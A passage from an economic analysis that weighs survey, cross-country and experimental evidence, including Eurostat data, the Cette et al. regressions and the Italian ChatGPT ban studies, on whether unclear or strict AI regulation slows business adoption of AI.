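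The firms may not welcome every kind of clarity, either. When the Cambridge researchers asked who should be responsible if AI causes harm, 38% of regulators chose the regulated financial institution. That would be a very clear rule, but only 18% of firms supported it. More firms (35%) wanted to decide case by case than chose any other answer, though this would leave each firm unsure of its position until something went wrong. Some respondents may use "clearer guidance" to mean guidance they would like better. A survey can't distinguish the two unless it asks about clearer rules together with the duties they would impose.

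In the DRCF survey, 88% of firms say they use formal standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. That can't be true of British business in general, since 80% of firms in DSIT's survey a year earlier neither used AI nor planned to. The DRCF's respondents must be firms with an unusual interest in AI governance. One of the five lessons the DRCF drew from the survey and its interviews was "clarity, not more rules". People responsible for compliance asked for worked examples and templates, and for regulators to show how existing rules apply to buying and using AI. But interviewees also made numerous calls for a new duty to make staff literate in AI, so some evidently wanted more rules as well.

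Surveys commissioned by technology vendors and law firms question people who are already interested in AI and ask about their concerns. CyNam and HCR Law's *AI in practice* (2026), for instance, grew out of forums that a technology network and a law firm hosted together, and it uses the hosts' own survey alongside other British research. Managers who attend such events have probably considered AI already and may well have a legal question about it. Of every 100 firms in the EU, about 11 have considered AI without adopting it, and six of those find the law unclear. An honest survey that mostly reaches firms like those 11 will therefore put the share that find the law unclear near 54%, and one that mostly reaches clients with a pending legal question will produce a higher figure.

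The sponsors also have something to gain. Law firms sell advice on unclear rules, and vendors sell products that strict rules make harder to sell. Sponsors decide what to ask and can choose which result goes into the headline. More companies are likely to say that they are "concerned" about regulation, or don't fully understand their obligations, than that they cancelled or postponed a project, because companies often operate without fully understanding the rules, as they do with tax law.

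These are the main results side by side, with the question that produced each:

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat data from the AI Council at BCCI | All EU firms covered | Considered AI, don't use it, and find the law unclear | 6% |
| The same | Firms that considered AI and don't use it | Unclear legal consequences as a reason | 54% |
| DSIT, 2025 | UK firms with at least five employees | Unclear regulation as a present or past obstacle | 28% |
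| DSIT, 2025 | UK firms planning to adopt | Unclear regulation as an obstacle | 43% |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | 118 UK financial firms | Lack of clarity in intellectual property law, the highest for any area | 18% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 financial firms worldwide | Clearer guidance as a top priority | 69% |

### Complaints rise with adoption

Firms usually discover barriers to using AI when they try to use it. A firm that has never tried to connect hiring software to its personnel records doesn't know that the contract fails to settle who is liable, or that nobody on the staff can test the results. Complaints about barriers therefore tend to be most common among the firms doing the most with AI, which makes it hard to use those complaints to explain why firms do little.

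Unclear law may hold firms back even where few of them cite it. In Bulgaria, for example, only 8.6% of firms used AI in 2025, one of the lowest rates in the EU. According to the AI Council's figures, 4.9% of Bulgarian firms had considered AI without using it, and half of those named unclear legal consequences. That is 2.5% of all firms, compared with 6% across the EU. Bulgarian firms were also less likely to cite missing expertise (3.6% of all firms, compared with 7.8% across the EU), but this doesn't show that Bulgaria has plenty of AI experts.

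Denmark and Finland, by contrast, lead the EU in adoption. Markeviciute reports that 15.4% of medium-sized Danish firms and 14.0% of Finnish ones named a lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI, compared with an EU average of 10.5%.

The same thing seems to have happened over time in Britain. Between the government's two surveys, the share of firms using AI doubled from 16% to 32%. The share complaining about limited skills also rose, from 60% to 67% among firms using AI and from 68% to 78% among those planning to. The later survey described the barrier more broadly, so part of the increase may come from the wording, but there is little sign that firms stop complaining as adoption spreads.

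An ONS finding helps to explain this. Of the firms that named a lack of expertise as a barrier, 62% were training or retraining staff to work with AI, compared with 26% of firms that reported no barriers. Many firms that report barriers are in the middle of adopting AI, while some that report none aren't trying to do much with it.

A regression relating Eurostat's barrier figures to adoption rates must account for causation in both directions. If adopting AI makes firms more likely to report unclear law as a barrier, such reports and adoption can rise together even when unclear law holds firms back.

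Eurostat's 54% covers only firms that have considered AI. This excludes firms that never looked at it, but it creates a different distortion, because a firm leaves the group as soon as it adopts. Suppose 100 firms are considering AI and 40 of them, or 40%, are worried about the law. Over the next year, 30 of the 60 unworried firms adopt AI. The worried share of the remaining firms is now 40 out of 70, or 57%, even though the law hasn't changed and no firm has changed its mind about it.

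So a rise or fall in this figure isn't evidence that the AI Act made the law less clear or clearer. The EU figure rose slightly, from 52.5% in 2024 to 53.6% in 2025, while Bulgaria's fell from 53.5% to 50.3% under the same Act. The share of the Bulgarian group worried about data protection rose from 38% to 48%, although the GDPR was the same in both years.

### How much adoption could clearer law release?

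Even if every firm answered sincerely, a list of barriers wouldn't show what would happen if one of them were removed. In Eurostat's group, 70.3% of firms lacked expertise and 53.6% found the law unclear. Those shares add up to 123.9%, so at least 23.9% of firms gave both reasons. This means that at least about 45% of the firms that named unclear law also lacked the expertise to use AI, which a clearer law would not have given them.

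The firms that named unclear law but not missing expertise can't be more than the 29.7% of the group that didn't name expertise. As a share of all EU firms, that is at most

0.297 × 11.1% ≈ 3.3%.

If every one of these firms adopted AI as soon as the law became clear, the EU's adoption rate would rise from 20% to about 23%. If the firms that also lacked expertise adopted too, it would reach 26%. The effect of clarity on this group is probably smaller than either increase, since many of these firms will have had other reasons not to adopt, such as cost or poor data.

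The estimate could be too low for two reasons. Some of the missing expertise may be legal, in which case a good template from the regulator would remove both barriers. The calculation also leaves out firms that had never considered AI. A few of them may have stayed away because they had heard that the law was unclear, although DSIT's results suggest that most saw no use for AI.

Firms may also call a law unclear because they haven't read it. Since February 2025, the AI Act has required firms to make sure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. European Commission guidance last updated in November 2025 says that this duty applies even to a company whose employees write advertisements with ChatGPT, and that the staff should be told about risks such as false output. The AI Council also points out that the duty wasn't on the Act's main list of provisions that carry fines. A manager who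 hadn't seen the guidance could honestly have told Eurostat that the legal consequences were unclear. That manager needed to be told about the guidance, and redrafting the Act would not have helped.

The DRCF's interviewers also judged much of the delay they heard about to be organisational. Their most direct evidence that unclear law prevents activity concerns providers. Lawyers and AI companies told them that regulators hadn't made clear where legal research ends and regulated legal advice begins. They said this doubt affected how companies designed and marketed products, and even whether a start-up pursued a product at all. A survey of deployers can't detect this effect, because firms don't report the absence of an unbuilt product as a barrier.

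The reasons firms give for not using AI also don't explain much about firms that use it cautiously. The DRCF found that buyers begin with back-office work and only later let AI deal with customers, partly to manage risk and partly to learn. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, firms rated 62% of their uses of AI as having low importance and only 16% as having high importance. Unclear law may be one reason for this pattern. All these surveys would count a bank as an adopter if it used AI to summarise meetings but kept it out of lending decisions until the liability question was settled.

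## Do countries with lighter or clearer rules adopt more AI?

When managers say unclear law made their firm cautious, they are guessing what the firm would have done under a different law. Comparing countries avoids that guess by looking at firms that do operate under different laws. But those firms also differ in size, industry, staff and management. AI adoption varies even between countries that share a law, which shows how much such differences can matter.

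### From 5% to 42% under one law

Eurostat asks firms in every EU country the same questions, and the AI Act applies in all of them. In 2025, 42.0% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Finland followed with 37.8% and Sweden with 35.0%, while Poland had 8.4% and Romania 5.2%.

Denmark and Romania share the same law, so it can't by itself explain the 37-point gap between them. In principle, the Act could deter Romanian firms more, for instance if Romania's authorities explained it badly. But few of its duties applied when firms answered the survey in early 2025, and countries ranked in a similar order before the Act existed. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares Eurostat's surveys going back to early 2021, before the European Commission proposed the law. It finds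 a rank correlation above 0.8 between years, where 1 would mean that the order never changed.

The Act may still have lowered adoption in every member state by a similar amount. Comparing one member state with one country outside the EU is a poor way to find out, because countries differ so much anyway. Across the 32 European countries in the survey, the standard deviation of adoption rates was 10 points in 2025. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve, the average gap between two countries picked at random is

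2 × 10 / √π ≈ 11 points.

So chance would produce an 11-point gap between a country with an AI law and a country without one even if the law had no effect.

The gaps have also been growing, since the standard deviation was only 4.9 points in 2021. ANSA's *13.5% of EU companies use AI, up 5.5%* (2025) gives the rates for 2024, which can be set beside those for 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase in points | Increase in per cent |
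|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 27.6% | 42.0% | 14.4 | 52% |
| Sweden | 25.1% | 35.0% | 9.9 | 39% |
| EU | 13.5% | 20.0% | 6.5 | 48% |
| Poland | 5.9% | 8.4% | 2.5 | 42% |
| Romania | 3.1% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 68% |

Denmark's adoption rate rose by about seven times as many percentage points as Romania's, but Romania's grew faster in proportion. The result of a difference-in-differences comparison would therefore depend on which measure a researcher used. Part of the rise in all countries may also come from a change to the questionnaire, because Eurostat added tools that generate pictures, video and sound to its list in 2025.

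Adoption can also accelerate suddenly without any change in national AI law. Lithuania's rate rose by 12.5 percentage points in the same year (Mort, 2025, *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence*), almost twice the increase for the EU as a whole.

### What Danish firms have that Romanian firms lack

Many Romanian firms have few digital records or systems for AI to work with. In Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 92% of small and medium-sized firms in Denmark reach a basic level of digital intensity, a measure of how many digital technologies a firm uses, compared with 44% in Romania. If only firms at this level can adopt AI, and the shares also hold for larger firms, about 46% of the Danish firms that could adopt AI had done so in 2025 (42 out of 92), compared with 12% of the Romanian ones (5.2 out of 44). Accounting for basic digitalisation would therefore cut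 the ratio between the two countries' adoption rates from eight to about four, leaving much of the gap unexplained.

Bick and colleagues found that richer European countries tend to have higher adoption rates. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of workers in 35 European countries, emphasises digitalisation more than wealth. In digitally intensive countries, workers whose jobs suit generative AI are much more likely than other workers to use it, while in the least digital countries the difference is smaller. Training and the amount of mental work in people's jobs help to distinguish the already digital countries from one another.

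That study also found that a worker's country still predicts AI use after accounting for education, occupation, industry and workplace size. Differences in law could explain part of the remaining variation between countries. But most of the 35 countries share the AI Act, so much of that variation must come from something else.

Small firms lag behind large ones in every country examined in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), written for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce. But differences in firm size can't explain much of the spread in these figures. In Germany, 33% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2026, compared with 49% of those with 50 to 249 and 73% of larger ones, according to *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) from Destatis, the German statistics office. The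 rate across all three groups was 37%. If Germany had no firms with more than 49 employees, its rate would therefore be 33%, only four points lower.

### Why American workers use AI more than European ones

The United States has no general federal AI law, and its workers use AI more than Europeans do. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in January and February 2026. In the United States, 43% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 32% across the six European countries, where rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK.

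The researchers used a standard method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to estimate how much of this gap comes from differences in the mix of workers and firms. For example, if half of US workers were graduates, and 60% of graduates and 30% of other workers used AI, the overall rate would be 45%. In a country where only a third of workers were graduates, the same rates within each group would give an overall rate of 40%. Education would then account for 5 points of any gap between the two countries, and other causes for the rest.

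In the real data, the European countries trailed the US by 10.9 points on average. Differences in education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 of those points. Occupation, industry and firm size mattered about twice as much as the workers' personal characteristics. The remaining 4.8 points are the part that regulation might explain, along with everything else the researchers didn't include. (If Europe has some unmeasured advantage, the effect of regulation could be larger than that.)

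The results for Sweden and the UK don't fit the idea that the AI Act explains the remainder. Sweden is under the Act, but its mix of workers and firms accounts for its entire gap with the US. The UK has no AI statute, though it kept the EU's data protection rules after Brexit. Its workers use AI less than American workers do, even though its mix is at least as favourable to AI, so the mix explains none of the gap.

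Management is a stronger candidate for explaining the gap in AI adoption between the US and Europe. When Bick and colleagues included employers' encouragement to use AI, the decomposition accounted for nearly all of the gap. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of their paper, concludes that management practices drove most of it. That conclusion is too strong, because the evidence is correlational. An employer may not encourage AI because its legal department is cautious about regulation, and the decomposition would then count an effect of regulation as an effect of management.

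General management quality is harder to explain as a result of AI law. Across just eight countries, management scores from interviews in 2013 and 2014, long before any AI law, correlate at 0.81 with AI adoption in 2025. The same pattern appears within Britain, where firms are under the same law. In 2023, 2% of firms in the worst-managed tenth used AI, compared with 20% in the best-managed tenth. The official report on the British data found a similar relationship after allowing for firms' age, size, industry and region, though well-managed firms may simply have more money and better staff.

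Language, which the decomposition didn't include, might also matter, since English speakers have the most training material and support to choose from. But Denmark and Finland lead the EU in adoption, far ahead of many countries where English is also a foreign language, so English can't be the main influence. Prices also explain little, since a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in the US and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and basic versions are free in all seven countries.

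There is a similar gap among firms. In early 2025, 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 4% of EU firms, though Sweden and Austria were both ahead of the US. The comparison slightly understates US adoption because the US survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees and the European one doesn't.

### Four countries and one questionnaire

Yotzov and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of firms inside and outside the EU. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked executives in four countries about the same list of technologies. The share of firms using at least one was 78% in the US, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

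The ranking only partly matches what opponents of AI rules would predict. The US and the UK, which had no general AI statute, ranked above Germany, which was under the AI Act. But Australia came last, and it had no AI statute either when its executives answered. The UK led Australia by 12 points and Germany by 6.

Some of these gaps may be inaccurate. The Australian rate comes from 602 firms, so sampling error alone could move it by about four points in either direction. The surveys also ran at different times, and the British rate rose from 61% to 71% in about nine months, roughly one point a month. American executives answered in November and German ones in January, so the American lead would probably have been a point or two larger if both groups had answered at the same time.

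Bick and colleagues criticise the survey's high rates because roughly 30% of the firms in the American sample have at least 100 employees, compared with 2% of all American firms. The questionnaire also asks executives about their own use of AI before it asks about the firm's, which may lead them to mix up the two. If the survey overestimated adoption equally in all four countries, their ranking would not change. But a different institution recruited each country's sample, and if one reached more large firms than the others, its country's adoption rate would look too high relative to the rest.

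None of these surveys measures how clear each country's law is. In most American states the rules are light but unclear, so if clarity were decisive, the US should adopt less AI than it does. The American lead fits the argument for light rules better than the argument for clear ones, although management and industry mix can also explain much of it.

National figures for 2026 make it look unlikely that the AI Act has greatly reduced adoption. The share of German firms using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to official statistics. The UK share was 35% in June 2026, according to ONS. The British and German questionnaires differ, which could easily hide a gap of several percentage points. Among firms with at least 250 employees, for instance, the share is 73% in Germany and 49% in the UK, and many large British firms said they weren't sure how extensively they used AI. Still,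 if the Act had halved adoption in Germany, 74% of German firms would be using AI without it, about twice the British share.

The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of small and mid-sized European companies use "AI and algorithmic management". That category includes software for planning shifts or tracking performance that may not use AI at all, so the 42% doesn't mean adoption has doubled since Eurostat's 20%.

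### Binding and voluntary rules in Asia

China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Its Interim Measures make providers that offer generative AI to the public responsible for what their systems produce, and require those whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt companies that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public, so an employer that uses a chatbot to draft reports has little to comply with.

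*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) provides the best available comparison between China and Western countries. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to search listed companies' earnings calls, and counted a firm as a lasting adopter if it described using or investing in AI in two consecutive quarters. By the end of 2025, about 86% of Chinese firms met this test, compared with 53% in the UK, 43% in the US and 32% in continental Europe.

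China, which had the earliest binding rules on generative AI, has by far the highest overall adoption rate at 86%, but its position evidently depends on which firms are counted. In the same presentation's industry breakdown, only about 41% of Chinese technology firms are lasting adopters, the lowest share of the four places. The presentation also describes technology as the leading industry everywhere, so the two calculations must count different sets of firms. The 86% may cover only the firms still holding calls at the end of 2025, while the industry figures cover every firm in the data since 2010.

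Rice and Guerrini warn that disclosure isn't the same as adoption. An executive who knows that investors like AI has a reason to mention it. The Chinese rules also barely address internal use, so even a reliable 86% figure would show only that strict rules for providers can coexist with wide use by deployers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, with labelling duties for generative AI and stricter duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and lending. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

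Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and use and contains no fines. It relies on voluntary guidelines and existing law to deal with harm.

Singapore has no general AI statute. It has published voluntary governance frameworks since 2019 and offers firms a toolkit, AI Verify, for testing their systems against recognised principles.

Neither Eurostat nor Yotzov and colleagues survey firms in these three countries, and Rice and Guerrini don't report them separately in their headline comparison. National surveys use their own definitions, so a difference between a Singaporean figure and a Danish one would mostly reflect differences in the questionnaires. South Korea and Japan could become a useful comparison, because South Korea introduced binding duties in 2026 and Japan did not. But researchers would need answers to the same question from both countries for several years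 before and after 2026.

### The thesis that found a 35-point effect

In *AI in Business*, a master's thesis at Central European University, Ion (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the AI Act by comparing France with the UK. Ion used difference-in-differences, with 2020 to 2023 as the period before the law and 2024 as the period after, and estimated that the Act lowered AI adoption in France by 35 percentage points.

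An effect that large is impossible on any official measure. Adoption can't fall below zero, so a loss of 35 points means that at least 35% of French firms would have used AI in 2024 without the Act. The highest rate in any EU country that year was 27.6%, in Denmark. The thesis itself quotes an official rate of 15% for British businesses in September 2024.

The first problem is the adoption data, which come from a file on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. A junior data analyst compiled the file from reports by universities, the OECD and the data company Statista. It is about the influence of AI-generated content on industries such as journalism and retail, and it is not based on a survey that asked a consistent sample of French and British firms the same question each year. The file shows British adoption dropping sharply in 2024, while the official statistics quoted in the thesis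 show it rising by five percentage points in a year.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first duties began in February 2025. Any effect in 2024 would have to come from firms reacting within a few months to duties that didn't yet apply.

The minus sign is also a product of the model. In the raw data French adoption rises in 2024 and British adoption falls, so a simple difference-in-differences estimate is positive and would suggest that the Act helped. The estimate turns negative only when Ion adds scores for each country's governance, innovation and digital capacity. In this model, each extra point on the governance score goes with 9.12 points more adoption. Suppose that France's score improved by 5 points relative to Britain's, and that its adoption rose by 10 points relative to Britain's. The model would expect a rise of

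5 × 9.12 ≈ 46 points,

and would blame the Act for the missing 36. The link between governance and adoption can't really be that strong, since a country that improved its score by 11 points would go from no adoption to 100%. Passing an AI law may also raise a country's governance score, in which case the control removes part of the effect that the thesis set out to measure.

These numbers are based on very little information. The model has seven coefficients, but its explanatory variables differ only by country and year, and two countries over five years give at most ten combinations. Splitting the adoption data by industry adds rows but no countries or years, so the data still cover only two countries and one year after the law.

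Ion's thesis acknowledges some of these limitations, including the short period and the small sample, and notes that the estimate isn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.089). That p-value is probably too low, because the calculation treats industries in the same country and year as independent evidence about the law. The thesis also argues that the two countries were on parallel paths beforehand because their adoption levels didn't differ significantly, but levels can be similar while one country is catching up with the other.

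Even with better data, a comparison of two countries that covers only one year after the law could not isolate the Act's effect, because everything else that changed in France but not in the UK in 2024 would still count as part of it. For example, Ion describes a French investment plan that sets aside €2.5 billion for AI and includes a programme to help more than 200 small and mid-sized firms adopt AI.

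## What do studies that isolate the effect of AI rules find?

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used Eurostat's surveys for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 to compare 24 industries in each of 15 countries. This gave them about 350 groups of firms, rather than the single pair in a comparison of France with Britain, so they could subtract lasting differences between countries and between industries before looking for an effect. Other researchers have run a randomised experiment on American managers, and have studied the four weeks in 2023 when Italy blocked ChatGPT. These designs are stronger than a raw comparison, but none of them varies the clarity of an AI rule while keeping its strictness the same.

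### Where European firms worry most

Cette and colleagues try to predict extensive adoption, the share of firms using at least three AI technologies, in a given industry, country and year. In words, their regression is

extensive adoption = obstacles that firms report + skills and digital access + government policies + ages of the workers + a constant for each country, industry and year.

The constant for Denmark accounts for the country's lasting traits, such as its wealth, and the constant for retail does the same for that industry. The constants for the years account for the general rise in AI use. The remaining variation shows whether Danish retailers use more AI than one would expect from their country and industry, and whether unusually many of them report obstacles.

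The constants also absorb any effect that the AI Act had on all 15 countries alike. The study can therefore show whether industries with more worried firms use less AI, but not how the Act affected AI use.

Eurostat asks about eight obstacles, which Cette and colleagues sort into three groups. The first contains only cost. The second, "personal concerns", covers legal uncertainty, data protection and ethics. The third, "mismatch", covers missing expertise, poor data, incompatible equipment and AI being of no use to the business. For each of the two larger groups, they combine the answers into a single score that captures as much as possible of what the answers have in common.

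The results for extensive adoption are below. A coefficient of −0.160 means that where the score is one standard deviation higher, extensive adoption is 0.160 standard deviations lower. The last row adds the three coefficients to show what happens if all the obstacles rise together.

| Obstacles | Average of 2021–2024 | 2025 | All years pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, ethical and privacy worries | −0.160 | 0.072 | −0.014 |
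| Mismatch | 0.028 | −0.271 | −0.122 |
| Cost | −0.111 | 0.015 | −0.011 |
| Sum | −0.243 | −0.184 | −0.147 |

In the earlier years, the coefficients for worries and cost are statistically significant, but the one for mismatch isn't. In 2025, only the mismatch coefficient is significant. The coefficient of −0.160 is also fairly small. Cette and colleagues convert a coefficient of −0.135 into 1.5 percentage points of extensive adoption, so −0.160 would be a little under two points.

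Their explanation is that the obstacles changed as AI spread. When the technology was new, firms hesitated because of the law, ethics and price. Later, the main difficulty was finding the people and data to use it. More firms reported legal uncertainty in 2025 than in 2021, but those early concerns no longer predicted which industries lagged behind.

The change between the two periods could also be a statistical artifact. Industries where many firms report one kind of obstacle tend to have many firms reporting the others too, so the regression has little information to separate their effects. An error that makes one coefficient too low will tend to make another too high. Between the two periods, the coefficient for worries rose by 0.232 while the one for mismatch fell by 0.299, so their sum changed much less than either. The pooled coefficient for worries is also oddly close to zero, given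 that three of the four surveys date from 2021 to 2024, when worries supposedly mattered most.

Cette and colleagues argue that the mismatch result is not an accident of this kind, because its pooled coefficient hardly changes when the three personal concerns enter the regression separately. That suggests skills and data mattered over the whole period, but it doesn't settle whether they suddenly mattered more in 2025. If the two estimates are independent, the change in the worries coefficient is slightly more than twice its standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but it could. Eurostat's longer list of technologies in 2025 may also have contributed, because a firm with two older ones and a chatbot would count as an extensive adopter that year but might not have before.

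### Legal uncertainty on its own

Even the −0.160 estimate doesn't separate legal uncertainty from ethical and privacy worries. A single score captures 81% of the variation in all three, because industries where many firms find the law unclear are mostly those where many firms also worry about personal data. If data protection was the real obstacle, clearer AI rules would have done little to remove it.

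When Cette and colleagues put each of the three worries in a separate regression, each is associated with less adoption. When they put all three in the same regression, none is statistically significant. Legal uncertainty then has a coefficient of −0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.07, so it could have had a noticeable effect on adoption or none.

Firms also drop out of Eurostat's obstacle figures once they adopt AI, which can bias the regression. Suppose ten out of 100 retailers worry about the law and then adopt AI anyway. Adoption rises by ten points and the share of worried non-users falls by ten. The regression would link fewer worries to more adoption, even though the worries had not stopped any of these retailers from adopting it. Obstacles that firms discover only by trying AI would bias the result in the opposite direction.

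Cette and colleagues deal with this by using an instrument, a substitute for the variable of interest that the firms being studied can't influence. For Danish retailers, the instrument is based on the average obstacles that retailers in the other countries report. Spanish retailers' answers don't change when Danish retailers adopt AI, so the arithmetic in the example no longer applies. The main results, which use one score for all eight obstacles, stay the same.

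The instrument doesn't correct for influences that retailers share across Europe. If the AI products on sale suit retail badly, shops in every country will report more obstacles and adopt less. It also doesn't separate legal uncertainty from the other worries, because they are just as closely linked in Spain as in Denmark.

### Rules on competition and dismissal

The same regressions include measures of some actual rules. In digitally intensive industries, heavier "digital market regulation" is associated with less AI use, which looks at first like evidence against regulating AI. The coefficient for extensive adoption is −0.788 in the pooled data and −2.758 in 2025.

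The index behind this result measures competition policy: antitrust investigations, merger control, and rules on fair trading and access to data in digital markets. Most of these place no duties on an employer choosing hiring software. The index also describes the law in 2018, three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The 15 countries had very similar scores that year, so one or two unusual countries could produce the result. Cette and colleagues call the result only indicative, although it holds when they use the average index for 2018 to 2023.

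Their finding on employment law is stronger. If strict dismissal rules make it costly to reorganise work around AI, the damage should be greatest in industries with high staff turnover. The researchers find that these industries do fall further behind in countries with strict rules than in countries with lenient ones, with a coefficient of −0.541 for extensive adoption. The result also holds in 2025, though less firmly. The researchers use turnover data from American industries to keep AI adoption from influencing the measure.

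This is evidence that strict rules can slow AI adoption even if they never mention AI. It also fits the theory of waiting, since a firm that can't easily undo a reorganisation has more to lose from a bad one. But dismissal rules differ in clarity as well as strictness, and Cette and colleagues measure only how strict they are.

### Managers reading about the law

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) reports an August 2019 experiment that avoided the problem of differences between countries by assigning information to American managers at random. The final sample, recruited through an online survey company, was 1,245 managers in health care, transport or retail at firms with at least 50 employees.

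Every manager read a short introduction about the spread of AI. The control group then read that executives would need to think about bias, safety, privacy and whether they could explain what their algorithms did. Four other groups read about these matters:

- **A general AI law:** the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and how they affect safety, bias and privacy.
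- **The industry's own regulator:** the Food and Drug Administration for health care, the road safety agency for transport, and the Federal Trade Commission for retail.
- **Existing law:** negligence, employment and civil rights law, which already applied to AI.
- **Privacy law:** California's Consumer Privacy Act, due to start in 2020.

The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in over the next year, from none to ten or more. The average was 3.4. Managers who had read about the general law chose 0.55 fewer processes than the control group, a reduction of 16%. The control group had also read about bias and safety, so the difference comes from the mention of law rather than those problems.

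The text about an industry's own regulator had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that rules for a particular industry deter managers less than a general law. But a significant estimate and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. The regulators' texts also varied in strictness, so the average across industries mixes lenient and strict approaches. Managers in transport read about an agency that wanted to remove unnecessary barriers, while managers in health care read that the FDA intended to approve AI products before they went on sale.

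In retail, each of the four texts reduced planned adoption by between 23% and 28%. The Federal Trade Commission had so far only held hearings, and managers read that duties would probably follow. Having a specialised regulator did not seem to reassure them. In transport, none of the texts had a significant effect, though that group was also the smallest.

The same four researchers later published a journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024). In their Brookings summary of it, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, they report that all four texts lowered managers' intention to adopt AI. They make no exception for rules from an industry's own regulator, so the contrast in the 2019 version deserves less weight than it gets in that version's abstract.

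In both versions, the reaction was strongest in small firms, defined as those with annual revenue below $10 million. Even these firms had at least 50 employees, so the experiment left out the great majority of American firms. The result is consistent with the argument about fixed compliance costs, although these managers hadn't yet paid any.

### A reminder is not a rule

The text about existing law reminded managers that negligent use of AI could make their firm liable and that automated hiring could lead to claims. It told them nothing new about what the law required, yet it reduced planned adoption at least as much as the text about a new statute did. The control group worked under the same law but hadn't just read about it.

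So the experiment measures the effect of reminding managers of legal risk. A manager whose lawyers have already discussed the matter might not react to the reminder. A real statute would come with months of advice from lawyers and vendors, and could have a much larger effect than a paragraph read during a survey of about seven minutes.

Lee and colleagues conclude that if vague existing law deters managers as much as a new statute would, replacing the vagueness with clear duties might raise adoption overall. This is a reasonable guess, but a new AI statute usually comes on top of existing law, as Colorado's does, so its deterrent effect might add to that of existing law.

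The researchers did not give different groups vague and clear versions of the same rule. To test clarity, they would have needed two texts about the same duty that differed only in precision, with a worked example or a template in one of them. Adding vague and precise versions of a stricter duty would show whether precision matters more when a rule demands more.

The budget answers suggest that managers were being cautious rather than giving up on AI. None of the texts significantly reduced the total amount they would spend. Managers who read about the general law put 3 percentage points more of the budget into developing an AI strategy, which mostly reduced the shares for training staff and buying products. The text about existing law also led managers to plan to hire more managers.

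The questions covered only the next year, so the answers don't distinguish managers who would adopt AI later from those who never would. Most of the texts about new rules gave 2020 as the starting date, so some managers may have meant to wait. The managers also answered before ChatGPT was released, when a firm adopting AI was more likely to be building a forecasting model than subscribing to an AI service. Most importantly, managers reported only what they intended to do, as the researchers' Brookings summary acknowledges.

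### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT provides evidence about how firms behave. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, on the grounds that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting the personal data used to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Hardly anyone had time to prepare, so firms' behaviour just before the ban is a good baseline.

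Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, examined the work of more than 36,000 software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing Italian users with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Each person also served as their own baseline.

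Overall output didn't change significantly. About 23% of users produced some output on an average day, and the ban's estimated effect was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. But Italians became less likely to close "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. The daily probability of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or by about a third.

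Output rose among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later. For the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were often wrong in ways that beginners couldn't spot. They also allow that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. The result concerns the ChatGPT of spring 2023, which was much worse at programming than the tools of 2026.

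An earlier version of the same study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. That figure measured releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish, while total activity showed no systematic change. The later version examined the same ban and the same website but changed the sample and the measure of output, and it found no overall effect. Advocates on either side should be careful with the 50% figure, since the later version replaced it.

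The ban was also easy to get around. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped in Italy, as did use of Tor, a network that does the same. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Many employers forbid such workarounds on their own networks, so employees may have used them mainly at home. Because people could get around the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates as a lower limit on the effects of actually losing access.

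### Analysts and share prices during the ban

Adoption can be observed more directly among financial analysts, because they publish what they write. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Comparing analysts of the same company removes the effect of that company's news. The researchers relied on software that detects AI-written text. Such software makes mistakes, but they could explain this result only if they changed in Italy when the ban began.

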